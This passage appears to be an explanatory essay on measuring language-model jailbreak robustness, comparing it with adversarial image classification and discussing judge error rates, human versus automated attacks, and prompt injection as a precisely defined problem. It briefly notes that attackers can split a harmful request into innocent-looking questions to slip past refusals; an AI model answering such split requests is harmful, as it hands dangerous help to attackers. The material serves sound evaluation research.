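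Finding the worst case is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers consistently outperformed people, so a good one gave a fairly reliable estimate of robust accuracy. With language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than the automated methods. The 82% success rate in the test of text likelihood is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve within that limit, and we don't know how much higher the maximum is.

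The language models that judge these attacks add errors of their own. Boreiko and colleagues compared their judge with their own labels for 2,000 responses. It agreed with them 92% of the time, missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly counted 4% of the failures as successes. If an attack really succeeded 1% of the time, a judge with these error rates would report

$$0.01\times0.82+0.99\times0.04\approx 4.8\%.$$

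A defence that cut the true rate from 1% to zero would change the reported rate only from 4.8% to 4%. The judge is accurate enough to distinguish a weak defence from a strong one, but not to compare two strong ones. Tests on images with known labels don't have this problem, except where an image's true label changes inside the ball.

Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system. Researchers can repeat a test on the same image classifier if its weights are published.

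Rando and colleagues therefore recommend that papers state whether they study a real security problem or try to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration of a real security problem can be valuable even if the problem is poorly defined, as long as the harm is clear. For work that aims at scientific understanding, they recommend small problems with exact rules, and suggest that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving harder ones.

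They also consider two replies. The first is that researchers have moved on to the problems that matter. Researchers could define a toy problem for language models, such as one where the attacker can add only a fixed-length prefix or make a limited number of changes to a sentence, but they have mostly chosen to study unrestricted attackers. The second is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images robustly, because a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to work out when the explanation would be correct. The boundary is still hard to draw, however, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

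The argument is convincing about measurement, because a claim that a model is "safe" is much harder to refute than a claim about an Lp ball. It is less convincing as a prediction that researchers won't be able to solve fuzzy problems until they solve the precise ones, because a company can reduce harm with filters, account checks and monitoring, as Facebook does with spam, without solving any toy problem.

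The argument also doesn't favour the Lp ball over other precise problems. A limit on text likelihood is just as exact, and a provider can enforce it. Prompt injection with a fixed user request and a forbidden action also has an exact perturbation set and a checkable outcome, and real attackers are restricted to that set. But it lacks a strong automated attack, which the Lp ball has had since PGD, so a good score on it would still be hard to trust.
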